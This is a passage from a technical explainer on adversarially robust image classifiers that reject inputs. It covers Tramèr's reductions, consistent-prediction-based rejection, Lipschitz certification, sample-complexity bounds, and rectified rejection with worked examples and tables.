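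$$\frac{(1+\alpha)\epsilon}{2} + \frac{(1-\alpha)\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

of $x$, where $g$ never gives a wrong one. So $h$ answers correctly at $z$, and its standard robust error at $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$ is at most the stratified robust risk of $g$. In the sign example, an attack of 5 steps and a search of 3 reach a point within 2 steps of the original, and no point the search considers is more than 8 steps away.

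Together with Theorem 1 this gives an equality:

$$\inf_f R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f,\alpha) \;=\; \inf_h R_{(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2}(h)$$

The left side ranges over all selective classifiers and the right side over all classifiers without a reject option. The equality concerns the best possible functions, so two networks of the same size, trained in the usual way, may not reach the same error.

Tramèr's reduction can be used to judge claims about selective classifiers. In his example, a hypothetical detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would yield a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best result he knew of without extra training data was about 79%. The leading model on RobustBench now has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, so anyone who reports more than that for a detector at 16/255 is implicitly claiming a record in ordinary robust classification. If the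 inner radius is a quarter of the budget, a budget of 12.8/255 would be enough to imply the same record.

The implied classifier would be slow, so rejection could still make the problem easier if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr knows of no way to gain robustness by using more computation, and he cites evidence that the amount of training data, not computing power, limits robustness. His reductions use no additional data because they only change what happens at prediction time.

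He states Theorem 5 for an arbitrary metric, but it fails for some. The proof uses a point halfway between the original and the altered input, and some metrics have no such points. Suppose any two different inputs are at distance 1, the budget is 1, and there are two inputs of different classes. An ordinary classifier can be perfectly robust at 1/2, since no other input is that close. Yet no detector can handle both inputs at distance 1, because each is an allowed perturbation of the other. The theorem holds for the norms used in practice. Theorem 4 holds for any metric, since at $\alpha = 0$ the search only has to be able to reach the original input.

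### Why neither construction is practical

Both constructions depend on searches that nobody knows how to do efficiently for neural networks in general. Applying $f_\delta$ exactly requires deciding whether the base classifier changes its answer anywhere in a ball with thousands of dimensions. Turning a selective classifier back into an ordinary one requires finding an accepted point in a similar ball. Gradient methods such as PGD, which consistent-prediction-based rejection uses, can search quickly, but they can miss a point that exists. If the search misses a change of class, $f_\delta$ accepts an input it should have rejected, and the guarantee no longer applies.

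Certified classifiers offer a partial solution. They come with a procedure that can sometimes prove that the predicted class is constant within a given distance of an input. A detector can accept the input when the procedure finds a proof and reject it otherwise. This keeps the protection against wrong answers, but the detector may reject more often than necessary because the procedure can fail even when the prediction is constant.

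Tramèr also compared published certified results and found them close to what his reductions predict. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier he considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, while a separate, efficient certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice these radii, the figures were 33% and 32%. Two pairs of results can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that the factor of 2 doesn't arise only because the reductions assume unlimited computing power.

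Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient reduction exists and thinks one is implausible, at least by his decoding approach. The equivalence still implies that if no classifier can be robust on some task, no selective classifier can be robust at the corresponding budget. But if robust classifiers exist and are merely hard to compute, as for some artificial tasks under standard cryptographic assumptions, the equivalence doesn't show that robust selective classifiers are also hard to compute, because an efficient selective classifier would imply only an inefficient ordinary one.

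### Is the radius the smallest possible?

Chen and colleagues say that their bound is tight and give an example on the number line, with labels $-1$ and $+1$, a constant $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2, and a base classifier that answers $+1$ to the right of $-\epsilon$ and $-1$ to the left. As printed, the probabilities of its three points add up to $1-\beta/2$ instead of 1. The explanation that follows mentions a point at $\alpha\epsilon/4$ that the list leaves out. Adding it with label $+1$ and probability $\beta/2$ repairs the example:

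| Position | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $-4\epsilon$ | $-1$ | $(1-\beta)/2$ |
| $-\alpha\epsilon/4$ | $-1$ | $\beta/2$ |
| $+\alpha\epsilon/4$ (missing from the printed list) | $+1$ | $\beta/2$ |
| $+4\epsilon$ | $+1$ | $(1-\beta)/2$ |

The two middle points have different labels and are only $\alpha\epsilon/2$ apart, so every selective classifier fails on at least one of them and has a risk of at least $\beta/2$. The base classifier gets the point at $-\alpha\epsilon/4$ wrong and the other three right under every allowed perturbation, so its standard robust error is also $\beta/2$.

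The repaired example proves the theorem's statement, but it is weaker evidence of tightness than it looks. The base classifier's error is $\beta/2$ at every radius from 0 to $\epsilon$, so the example would be just as consistent with a better theorem with a smaller radius in place of $\epsilon'$.

A simpler example shows that the radius in the bound cannot be less than $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. It has one input with label $-1$ at $-(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$ and one with label $+1$ at $+(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$, each with probability 1/2. They are exactly $(1+\alpha)\epsilon$ apart, so by the separation condition every selective classifier has a stratified robust risk of at least 1/2. A base classifier with its boundary at 0 has no robust error at any radius below $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$, so a bound with a smaller radius would give a risk of 0 when the true minimum is 1/2.

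### Which margins make rejection worthwhile

The benefit of a smaller radius depends on how many inputs it saves. If the base classifier labels every clean input correctly, an attacker with radius $r$ can cause an error on exactly those inputs whose margin is at most $r$ (leaving aside inputs that lie precisely at the limit). Let $p$ be the density of the margins and $F(r) = \int_0^r p(t)\,dt$ the share of inputs with margin at most $r$. In these terms, Theorem 3 of Chen and colleagues gives the curve of $f_\delta$ for any $\delta$ up to 1/2 as

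$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f_\delta,\alpha) = F\big(\max\{(1-\delta)\epsilon,\ (\alpha+\delta)\epsilon\}\big)$$

The first radius is the larger one until $\alpha$ reaches $1-2\delta$. The curve is flat up to that point because the errors there are wrong answers, which don't depend on the inner radius. It rises once the inner radius is large enough for the attacker to reach the rejection zone of inputs that were otherwise safe. The total robust loss for a given rejection loss is

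$$L_\epsilon(f_\delta;\ell^{\text{rej}}) = F\big((1-\delta)\epsilon\big) + \int_{(1-2\delta)\epsilon}^{\epsilon} \ell^{\text{rej}}(u)\,p(u+\delta\epsilon)\,du$$

Here $u$ is an input's margin minus $\delta\epsilon$, which is the size of the perturbation that brings the input to the edge of the rejection zone.

These formulas equal the bound in Theorem 1 only under an assumption that the theorem doesn't state. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker must move the input more than $\delta\epsilon$ past the boundary. If the region with the wrong class is a thin sliver, all of it may lie within the rejection zone. The attacker then can't succeed, and the flat part of the true curve may be lower than the formula gives. The formulas are exact for a straight boundary with plenty of space on both sides.

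The hypothetical classifiers A and B from the earlier comparison both come from a simple case in which margins are spread evenly between 0 and $2\epsilon$ and $\delta = 1/4$. A share of 0.375 of the inputs have margins below $3\epsilon/4$, so A's curve is 0.375 for every $\alpha$ up to 1/2. After that it equals $(\alpha + 1/4)/2$, which reaches 0.625 at $\alpha = 1$. B's curve is that of the base classifier, which fails on every input with a margin up to $\epsilon$. Half of the inputs have such margins, so the curve is flat at 0.5.

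Other values of $\delta$ give different curves from the same base classifier:

| $\delta$ | Risk at $\alpha = 0$ | Risk at $\alpha = 1/2$ | Risk at $\alpha = 1$ | Loss under the linear ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 (A) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.4375 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The widest rejection zone gives by far the lowest robust error with detection, 0.25, but its linear-ramp loss is no better than that of never rejecting. For these margins the linear-ramp loss is $1/2 - \delta/2 + \delta^2$, which is lowest at $\delta = 1/4$. A developer who tuned $\delta$ for detection alone would choose a value too large to minimize the linear-ramp loss.

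As noted earlier, A ties with B under a constant rejection loss of 1/2 unless $p_{\text{rej}}$ is above zero. A rejects the 12.5% of clean inputs with margins below $\epsilon/4$. If the boundary is straight, an attacker can make A accept all of these inputs and misclassify them, so $p_{\text{rej}}$ is zero and the two classifiers tie.

When margins aren't spread evenly, it is easiest to look at one input at a time. The losses below are for the linear ramp with $\delta = 1/4$ and a straight boundary.

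| Margin of the input | Loss without rejection | Loss with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7\epsilon$ | 1 | 1 |
| $0.9\epsilon$ | 1 | 0.35 |
| $1.1\epsilon$ | 0 | 0.15 |
| $1.3\epsilon$ | 0 | 0 |

Rejection is useless when no margins lie between $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ and $(1+\delta)\epsilon$. An attacker can push inputs with smaller margins well past the boundary but can't bring inputs with larger margins near it. If half of all margins were below $\epsilon/2$ and the rest above $3\epsilon/2$, no $\delta$ up to 1/2 would change the risk at any $\alpha$.

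Rejection can be harmful when margins cluster just above $\epsilon$, depending on the rejection loss. If every margin were $1.1\epsilon$, the base classifier would be perfectly robust, and adding the rejection zone would let an attacker get any input rejected by moving it $0.85\epsilon$. A step at any $\alpha_0$ up to $1-\delta$ doesn't penalize those rejections, but a step at 1 penalizes all of them, so under standard robust error $f_\delta$ can never beat its base classifier.

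Rejection helps most when many inputs have margins just below $\epsilon$. Tramèr's attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier give a rough idea of the margins of a real network. Robust accuracy was 79% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. About 20% of the images therefore have margins between 4/255 and 10/255, and another 15% have margins between 10/255 and 13/255.

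Suppose the budget is 10 steps and the classifier rejects inputs within 3 steps of the boundary. If the margins between 4 and 10 steps are spread evenly, the formula gives a risk of about 31% for every $\alpha$ up to 0.4, compared with 41% for the base classifier. At $\alpha = 1$ it gives 56%. The 15-point increase at $\alpha = 1$ is larger than the reduction of about 10 points at small $\alpha$ because this network has more images per step just above the budget than just below it. These estimates come from a single attack, and a stronger one would show smaller margins.

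### How many training examples a robust selective classifier needs

The results so far concern existing classifiers, but a learner must use a finite training set to produce a classifier that is robust on new inputs. The constructions also help here, because they use no training data. A learner can train an ordinary classifier and then reject inputs near its boundary. Any guarantee for learning an ordinary classifier that is robust at $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$ therefore becomes a guarantee for a selective classifier at budget $\epsilon$.

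The usual guarantees concern a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$ of two-label classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. Its VC dimension $v$ is the largest number of inputs that members of $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite $v$ is enough for the learner to succeed by picking the member of $\mathcal{H}$ with the fewest training errors.

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that this simple method can fail when the classifier must be robust. The paper constructs a class with VC dimension at most 1 whose members each give a wrong label at a few isolated points inside the balls around the inputs. The training set reveals which members are safe around the inputs it contains, but not around other inputs. For any number of examples $m$, there is a version of the problem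 in which some member is perfectly robust, yet every learner that must choose a member of the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

They also proved that a learner can succeed if it may return a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote among members. A selective classifier loses nothing by this, since $f_\delta$ is already outside the class. But their bound on the number of examples grows with the product of $v$ and the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. The dual can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$. For $v = 10$ that is 2,047, so the product could be about 20,000, compared with 10 for ordinary learning.

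Two papers removed this factor in 2026. The method in Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) draws many random resamples of the training set, finds the member of $\mathcal{H}$ with the fewest robust errors on each, and takes a majority vote. A single such member may be wrong somewhere in the ball around almost any new input. But members trained on different resamples tend to be wrong at different points, so most of them are right at any given point.

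Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, build each resample by keeping every example with probability 1/2. When some member of the class is perfectly robust on the training set, they prove that leaving out one example at a time and testing the vote on it produces at most $60v$ failures, however large the training set is. They also cover the case where no member is perfect. Applied at the smaller radius and combined with Theorem 1, their result implies that

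$$m = O\!\left(\frac{v+\log(1/\kappa)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

examples are enough to obtain, with probability at least $1-\kappa$, a selective classifier $\hat f$ with

$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(\hat f,\alpha) \le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_{(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2}(h) + \tau$$

If some member of the class has zero robust error at the smaller radius, the $\tau^2$ in the bound becomes $\tau$. Montasser proved the bound for this easier case independently and by a different argument, which is some reassurance about such new results. His bound for the general case has an extra logarithmic factor, so the general bound above has only one proof.

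Permission to reject reduces the error that the learner can approach, because the best member of the class has to withstand a smaller attack. It doesn't reduce the number of examples that this bound requires, because that number doesn't depend on the radius.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound matches the one for ordinary learning, up to a constant, so in the worst case over all distributions robustness needs no additional data. For two Gaussian clouds in $n$ dimensions, Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs at least about $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. The two results are compatible because the worst-case bound for ordinary learning is far higher than the Gaussian task requires. Tramèr notes that the Gaussian result extends to detectors, and by the equivalence it extends to any inner radius, with the attack rescaled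 to match.

These guarantees bound the number of examples needed, not the amount of computation. Montasser proves that, for some classes, any learner that relies on a black-box procedure for minimizing robust training error must call that procedure at least as many times as the dual VC dimension, however much data the learner has. For linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension is about as small as $v$, so computing the vote is manageable if running the procedure is. For neural networks, adversarial training only approximates the procedure, and the guarantees don't cover the approximation.

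## How does consistent-prediction-based rejection work?

Consistent-prediction-based rejection (CPR) is a practical version of $f_\delta$, the rule that rejects every input within $\delta\epsilon$ of the base classifier's decision boundary. Chen and colleagues replace the exact search of that neighbourhood with PGD. CPR predicts a label for each image, runs a small PGD attack to try to change that label, and rejects the image if the attack succeeds.

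Laidlaw and Feizi had already proposed this in *Playing it Safe*, where they ran an attack at prediction time to judge whether an input was too close to the boundary. They built such a classifier as a baseline for their own trained rejector. Tramèr used the same check, at half the budget, in a proof but did not build it. Chen and colleagues credit both and claim to be the first to implement and evaluate the defence systematically. That seems fair if "systematically" is the key word, since Laidlaw and Feizi had built a version but attacked it only with 100 steps of PGD.

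### The algorithm

The rule searches within a consistency radius $\tilde\epsilon$, which corresponds to $\delta\epsilon$ in the theory. Given an image $x$, it works as follows:

1. The base classifier predicts a class $\hat y(x)$.
2. PGD starts at $x$ itself and takes $m$ steps of size $\eta$. Each step makes $\hat y(x)$ less probable and then pulls the image back to within $\tilde\epsilon$ of $x$.
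3. The base classifier predicts again at the end point, $T(x)$.
4. If the two predictions agree, the rule returns $\hat y(x)$. If they differ, it returns $\bot$.

The search is almost the same as the attack used in adversarial training, except that its loss uses the predicted class, because nobody knows the true label at test time. The search also has no random start, so the same image always gets the same answer.

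We can trace two images through a toy sign reader with two classes, "60" and "80". Its score $s$ for the predicted class is a linear function of the colour values, and the probability of that class is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Colour values range from 0 to 1, and shifting each one by 0.001 in the direction that lowers $s$ reduces $s$ by 0.4. The example uses Chen and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10: $\tilde\epsilon = 0.0055$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $m = 10$.

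| Step | Distance from the input | Clean "60" sign: probability of "60" | Attacked "60" sign: probability of "80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.0055 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The search lowers the clean sign's score from 3.0 to 0.8. The second prediction is still "60", so the rule accepts the image. The other image is a "60" sign that an attacker has pushed slightly past the boundary, so the reader labels it "80" with a score of 1.5. The search lowers that score to −0.7, which changes the prediction to "60", so the rule rejects the image.

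The rule can't simply return the second prediction, even though it is correct here. A clean "80" sign equally close to the boundary would go through the same steps, and its first prediction would be correct.

In this linear example, the check is the same as a confidence threshold. The search can lower the score by at most 2.2, so the rule accepts exactly those images whose predicted class starts with a probability above 0.90. In a real network, the slope varies from image to image, so two images with the same confidence can lie at different distances from the boundary, and CPR may reject only the nearer one.

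### Setting the consistency radius

A developer sets the consistency radius by deciding how many correct answers to lose to rejection. Chen and colleagues choose a permitted rejection rate for clean validation images that the base classifier labels correctly, then look for a radius that produces about that rate.

| Data | Permitted rejection rate | Consistency radius | PGD steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
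| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 20 | 0.01 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.0055 | 10 | 0.001 |

On the scale from 0 to 255, the radius is about 25 grey levels for MNIST but only 1.4 for the colour photographs.

The calibration is fairly coarse. Chen and colleagues considered four radii per dataset (0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on MNIST, and 0.004 to 0.006 on the other two). They used 1,000 validation images, so one per cent of the correctly labelled MNIST images is about ten. They report that a wide range of settings gave good results, so the coarseness may not matter much.

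Using more steps also raises the rejection rate, because a longer search finds more changes of class. Chen and colleagues found that both a larger radius and more steps improved robustness at $\alpha = 0$ and could reduce it at large $\alpha$. The gain from extra steps soon became minor.

Images that the base classifier gets wrong don't count towards the permitted rate. They tend to lie close to the boundary, and rejecting them is usually an improvement. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network labels 84.84% of clean test images correctly. With CPR, it rejects 9.57% of the test images and labels 89.05% of the rest correctly. These figures imply that CPR rejects about 5% of the images the network would have got right and about 35% of those it would have got wrong. Chen and colleagues remark that the rule can reject a majority of the misclassified inputs. The same calculation shows that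 it rejects about two thirds of them on MNIST, but less than half on CIFAR-10.

In theory, a much larger radius is often better. For robust error with detection at 8/255, the best choice is $\delta = 1/2$, which gives a consistency radius of 4/255. But a classifier with an exact check answers a clean image correctly only if the base classifier is right everywhere within the consistency radius, so its clean accuracy equals the base classifier's robust accuracy at that radius, as Tramèr notes for his own construction.

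Laidlaw and Feizi measured the downside of this on CIFAR-10, using an adversarially trained network from 2019 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They define adversarial error as the share of images that an attacker can alter so that the classifier accepts and misclassifies them.

| Rejection radius | Clean images answered correctly | Clean images rejected | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 0% | 50.9% |
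| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 11.7% |

Few applications could tolerate a classifier that rejects 30% of ordinary photographs. The limit on the rejection rate, more than the theory, keeps the consistency radius on CIFAR-10 so small.

### What an exact check would achieve at these radii

The calibration never uses the attacker's budget, so $\delta = \tilde\epsilon/\epsilon$ depends on the budget used to test the classifier. Chen and colleagues test at the training budget and at a larger one. If the search were exact, Theorem 1 would give the following values.

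| Data and budget | $\delta$ | Effective radius $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ | Holds for $\alpha$ up to $1-2\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.2, or $2\epsilon/3$ | 1/3 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.3, or $3\epsilon/4$ | 1/2 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 0.18 | 6.6/255, or about $0.82\epsilon$ | about 0.65 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10, 16/255 | about 0.09 | 14.6/255, or about $0.91\epsilon$ | about 0.82 |

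On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, the base classifier would have to withstand only 6.6 steps per colour value instead of 8, provided the inner radius is at most about 5.2 steps. This reduction is modest, and at 16/255 it is even smaller relative to the maximum perturbation.

MNIST at 0.4 is the most favourable case. The effective radius there is 0.3, the same budget used to train the base classifier. Chen and colleagues measured 84.7% robust accuracy at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4 for their adversarially trained MNIST network. When a network's robustness drops this sharply just past its training budget, even a small reduction in the effective radius can greatly increase robust accuracy.

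### What happens when the search fails

If PGD finds a different class within the consistency radius, the boundary is within that radius. PGD can miss, so the boundary may still be that close even when PGD finds nothing. Laidlaw and Feizi state this as an implication that becomes an equivalence only if the attack never misses.

CPR can miss a nearby change of class in several ways. The search follows the local slope from a single starting point and may stop where no small step lowers the predicted class's probability further. It lowers that probability without aiming at any particular alternative, so it may pass by a small region of another class. The algorithm also checks only the end point, so it ignores a change of class that occurs along the way and then reverses.

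Because of such misses, the bound in Theorem 1 doesn't cover the deployed rule. The misses invalidate only the half of the proof that deals with wrong answers. An attacker who knows this can look for a misclassified image on which the search fails to find the boundary, even if it is very close.

The half that deals with rejections survives, because every rejection by CPR still comes from a real change of class within $\tilde\epsilon$. Some of the guarantee can be saved as a result, although Chen and colleagues don't state it. If CPR rejects an image within $\alpha\epsilon$ of the original, the base classifier makes an error within $(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon$. If CPR accepts a wrong answer within $\epsilon$, the base classifier gives that wrong answer too. So for every $\alpha$ up to $1-\delta$,

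$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(\text{CPR},\alpha) \le R_\epsilon(f^*)$$

however poor the search is. CPR can't be worse than its own base classifier in this range, which reaches about 0.82 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 2/3 on MNIST at 0.3. The improvement over the base classifier is the part that depends on the search and has to be established by attacking the rule.

The MNIST results suggest how often the search misses. At $\alpha = 1$, an exact check fails on exactly the images where the base classifier makes an error within $(1+\delta)\epsilon$. For a budget of 0.3, that distance is 0.4, at which the adversarially trained network had no robust accuracy, so an exact check would fail on every test digit. Yet the most successful of three attacks designed to make CPR reject digits did not succeed on 12.3% of them.

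For each of those digits, either the search missed a nearby change of class or the attack never tried the right image. A tester could find out which by taking a known misclassified image at distance 0.4 and moving it back by 0.1 towards the original. If CPR accepts the moved image with the right class, the search missed a change known to exist. With a base classifier trained by another method, TRADES, the strongest attack failed on only 0.4% of digits, so frequent misses are not inevitable.

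### Replacing the search with a proof

A certified check accepts an image only if it proves that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, so it doesn't miss such changes. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) built this kind of check into the network as an extra output for rejection.

They rely on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast an output can change as the input moves. Let $z_i(x)$ be the network's score for class $i$ before it converts scores into probabilities, and let $K_i$ be an upper bound on how much that score can change per unit of distance. The network accepts its top class $j$ at radius $r$ only if

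$$z_j(x) > \max_{i\ne j}\big\{z_i(x) + (K_i+K_j)\,r\big\}$$

Within $r$ of $x$, the score of the top class $j$ can fall by at most $K_j r$, and the score of any other class $i$ can rise by at most $K_i r$. If the inequality holds, no other class can score higher than $j$ within that distance.

With $r = \delta\epsilon$, this check could replace the PGD search. It may reject too often, because the bounds can be larger than the network's true rates of change. But the same bounds limit the damage. Take a clean image that the network labels correctly and can certify at $\epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon, (1-\delta)\epsilon\}$:

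- **Small perturbations.** A move of $\alpha\epsilon$ reduces the lead over class $i$ by at most $(K_i+K_j)\alpha\epsilon$. The remaining lead exceeds $(K_i+K_j)\delta\epsilon$, so the network still accepts the right class.
- **Large perturbations.** After a move of $\epsilon$, a wrong class $i$ can lead by less than $(K_i+K_j)\delta\epsilon$, which is too little for the network to accept it.

So the stratified robust risk is at most the share of clean images that the network does not both label correctly and certify at $\epsilon'$. This bound follows directly from Leino and colleagues' bound, although they don't consider an inner radius. It has the same form as Theorem 1, and a tester can compute it without running an attack.

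On CIFAR-10, their network classified and certified 58.4% of test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, where the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. With $\alpha = 1/4$ and the best $\delta$, that result guarantees a stratified robust risk of at most 41.6% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 57.6/255.

Certification comes with lower accuracy. The certified network labelled 77.0% of clean images correctly before any rejection, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network in the same comparison. At a radius of 36/255, it would reject nearly a quarter of the images it labels correctly. Some of those rejections are probably unnecessary, since 69.2% of the images withstood PGD at that radius but only 58.4% were certified. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) attributes such over-rejection to the usual way of bounding the Lipschitz constant, which multiplies together a separate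 bound for each layer.

Developers also can't attach such a certificate to just any network. For a network with standard training on CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues computed a global Lipschitz bound above ten million, compared with 15.8 for a network trained to keep the bound small. The distance measure is another obstacle, because CPR's $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0055 allows CIFAR-10 perturbations with $\ell_2$ length up to about 78/255, more than twice the radius in Leino and colleagues' experiment. They found their layer-by-layer bound loose for $\ell_\infty$ and pointed to other certification methods designed for that norm.

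This kind of certificate took 0.4 seconds to compute for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, because each image needs only one forward pass and the Lipschitz bound is computed only once, after training. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a prediction statistically from many noisy copies of the image, took more than ten hours on the same task. It certified more images (64.2%), but its guarantee holds only with high probability.

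### Choosing and training the base classifier

CPR has no trainable parts of its own and works with any base classifier that has gradients. Chen and colleagues use standard adversarial training and TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Standard adversarial training fits the network only to perturbed images. TRADES, as Leino and colleagues describe it, balances correct predictions and robust predictions as separate goals. Its loss is

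$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,h(x')\big)$$

$h(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards the right label on the clean image. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes any change in the prediction on nearby images, whether or not the prediction is right.

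In principle, the second term suits CPR well because CPR also compares predictions without using the true label. Without rejection, the TRADES network on SVHN had 52.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.1% for standard adversarial training, and their clean accuracies were nearly the same. On CIFAR-10 the robust accuracies were closer, at 48.7% for TRADES and 47.6% for standard adversarial training, and TRADES had lower clean accuracy (82.12% against 84.84%).

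Both CIFAR-10 networks are small ResNet-20s, and their robust accuracy is about 25 points below the leading model's 73.71%. It is unknown how much CPR would add to a model that strong. Chen and colleagues also train at the full budget of 8/255, although with an exact check the base classifier would need to withstand only 6.6/255. Training at a slightly smaller budget might give better clean accuracy for the same stratified risk, but they don't test this.

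Neither the training nor the rejection rule uses $\alpha$ or a rejection loss, so a developer can train one classifier, calibrate it once and evaluate it under any rejection loss. The choice of radius still suits some rejection losses better than others, so a developer who knows which one will apply should account for it when calibrating.

### The cost of each prediction

Each prediction requires $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes for the search, plus two forward passes for the predictions at $x$ and $T(x)$. That makes 22 passes with the ten steps used on CIFAR-10 and 42 with the twenty used on MNIST, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, a network that normally answers in 5 milliseconds would need about 110 milliseconds with ten steps.

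Adding hardware does little to shorten the delay for a single image, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Chen and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation. It matters most in applications like the sign reader in a moving car, which has to answer quickly. The 2023 design runs the full computation on every sign, whether or not anyone has altered it.

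## How does adversarial training with rectified rejection work?

CPR needs about 20 extra passes through the network to check each prediction. Rectified rejection needs only one pass in total, because Pang and colleagues add a small output to the network that estimates how reliable the network's confidence is. They train this output together with the classifier and reject any image whose confidence, corrected by this estimate, falls below a threshold.

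Pang and colleagues also changed the goal of rejection from catching adversarial inputs to catching misclassified ones, whether the mistake comes from an attack, a blurred lens or an ordinary error by the network. Most earlier detectors tried to reject adversarial inputs, which made sense when networks misclassified nearly all of them. But an adversarially trained network labels more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a detector that rejected every attacked image would throw away many right answers.

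### Why confidence can mislead

Suppose a network is given an attacked "speed limit 60" sign and assigns a probability of 0.70 to "80", 0.25 to "60" and 0.05 to everything else. Its confidence is 0.70, the same as if it had correctly assigned 0.70 to "60". The probability of the true class, 0.25, would show that the prediction is wrong, but finding it requires knowing the true label.

Pang and colleagues call this second number the true confidence and treat it as an oracle. They gave a rejector the true labels of the CIFAR-10 test images to see how much it could gain from the true confidence. They set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images, then measured accuracy on the images the rejector accepted.

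| ResNet-18 and input | No rejection | Rejection by confidence | Rejection by true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, clean | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100.0% |
| Standard training, 10-step PGD | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training, clean | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarial training, 10-step PGD | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

Under attack, the adversarially trained network gets about 43 of every 100 accepted answers wrong when it rejects inputs based on confidence, and about 11 when it uses the oracle instead. Pang and colleagues want to narrow that gap.

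These accuracies count only accepted images, so they can be high even when a classifier rejects most images. The network with standard training gets only 0.22% of the attacked images right, so the oracle reaches 100% by rejecting at least 99.78% of them. In the last row, the network gets 53.58% of the attacked images right and the oracle's accuracy is 88.75%, so the oracle accepts at most about 60% of the images. With a perfect estimate of the true-class probability, a car could detect which signs its network had misread, but it would still have no speed limit for them.

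### When the true-class probability separates right from wrong

Even the oracle makes mistakes with a single threshold. With ten classes, a network can classify one image correctly while giving the true class a probability of only 0.35. On another image, it might give the true class 0.40 and a wrong class 0.45. No threshold on the true-class probability accepts the first answer and rejects the second.

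The first lemma of Pang and colleagues removes such cases by looking only at inputs with confidence above 1/2. Write $q(x)$ for the confidence and $q_y(x)$ for the probability of the true class $y$. If $q(x) > 1/2$, then

$$q_y(x) > \tfrac12 \;\text{ if the answer is right,}\qquad q_y(x) < \tfrac12 \;\text{ if it is wrong.}$$

When the answer is right, the true class is the top class, so $q_y(x) = q(x) > 1/2$. When the answer is wrong, another class has probability $q(x) > 1/2$, which leaves the true class with at most the remainder, so $q_y(x) \le 1 - q(x) < 1/2$.

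The lemma holds for any classifier and any cause of error because it uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1. It therefore doesn't provide a way to obtain $q_y(x)$ at test time.

### Training an estimate of the missing number

The rectified confidence is the ordinary confidence multiplied by a learned factor $A(x)$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat q(x) = q(x)\,A(x)$$

The ideal factor is $A^*(x) = q_y(x)/q(x)$, which makes the rectified confidence equal to the true-class probability. This factor is 1 for every correct answer and $0.25/0.70$, or about 0.36, for the misread sign above.

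A small network called the auxiliary head produces $A(x)$. It takes the features that the main network has already computed for classification, passes them through a few layers and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Reusing these features keeps the extra computation small.

The head could instead estimate the true-class probability directly. Pang and colleagues expected multiplication to be easier to learn, since confidence already equals the true-class probability whenever the classifier is correct. They also wanted to keep the two outputs from competing for the network's capacity. The experiments modestly support this choice. Under 10-step PGD, accuracy on accepted images was 58.39% with the product and 56.97% with a head that estimated the probability directly. Corbière and colleagues had used a similar construction in 2019 to predict a classifier's failures, but without adversarial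 attacks.

During training the label is known, so the true-class probability can serve as the target. The loss is the binary cross-entropy between target and estimate:

$$\ell_{\text{RR}} = -q_y\log \hat q - (1-q_y)\log(1-\hat q)$$

For a fixed target, this is lowest when $\hat q = q_y$. Pang and colleagues argue that a simpler target, 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, discards information because it treats a wrong answer where the true class got 0.45 the same as one where it got 0.01.

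The full objective adds this loss to adversarial training:

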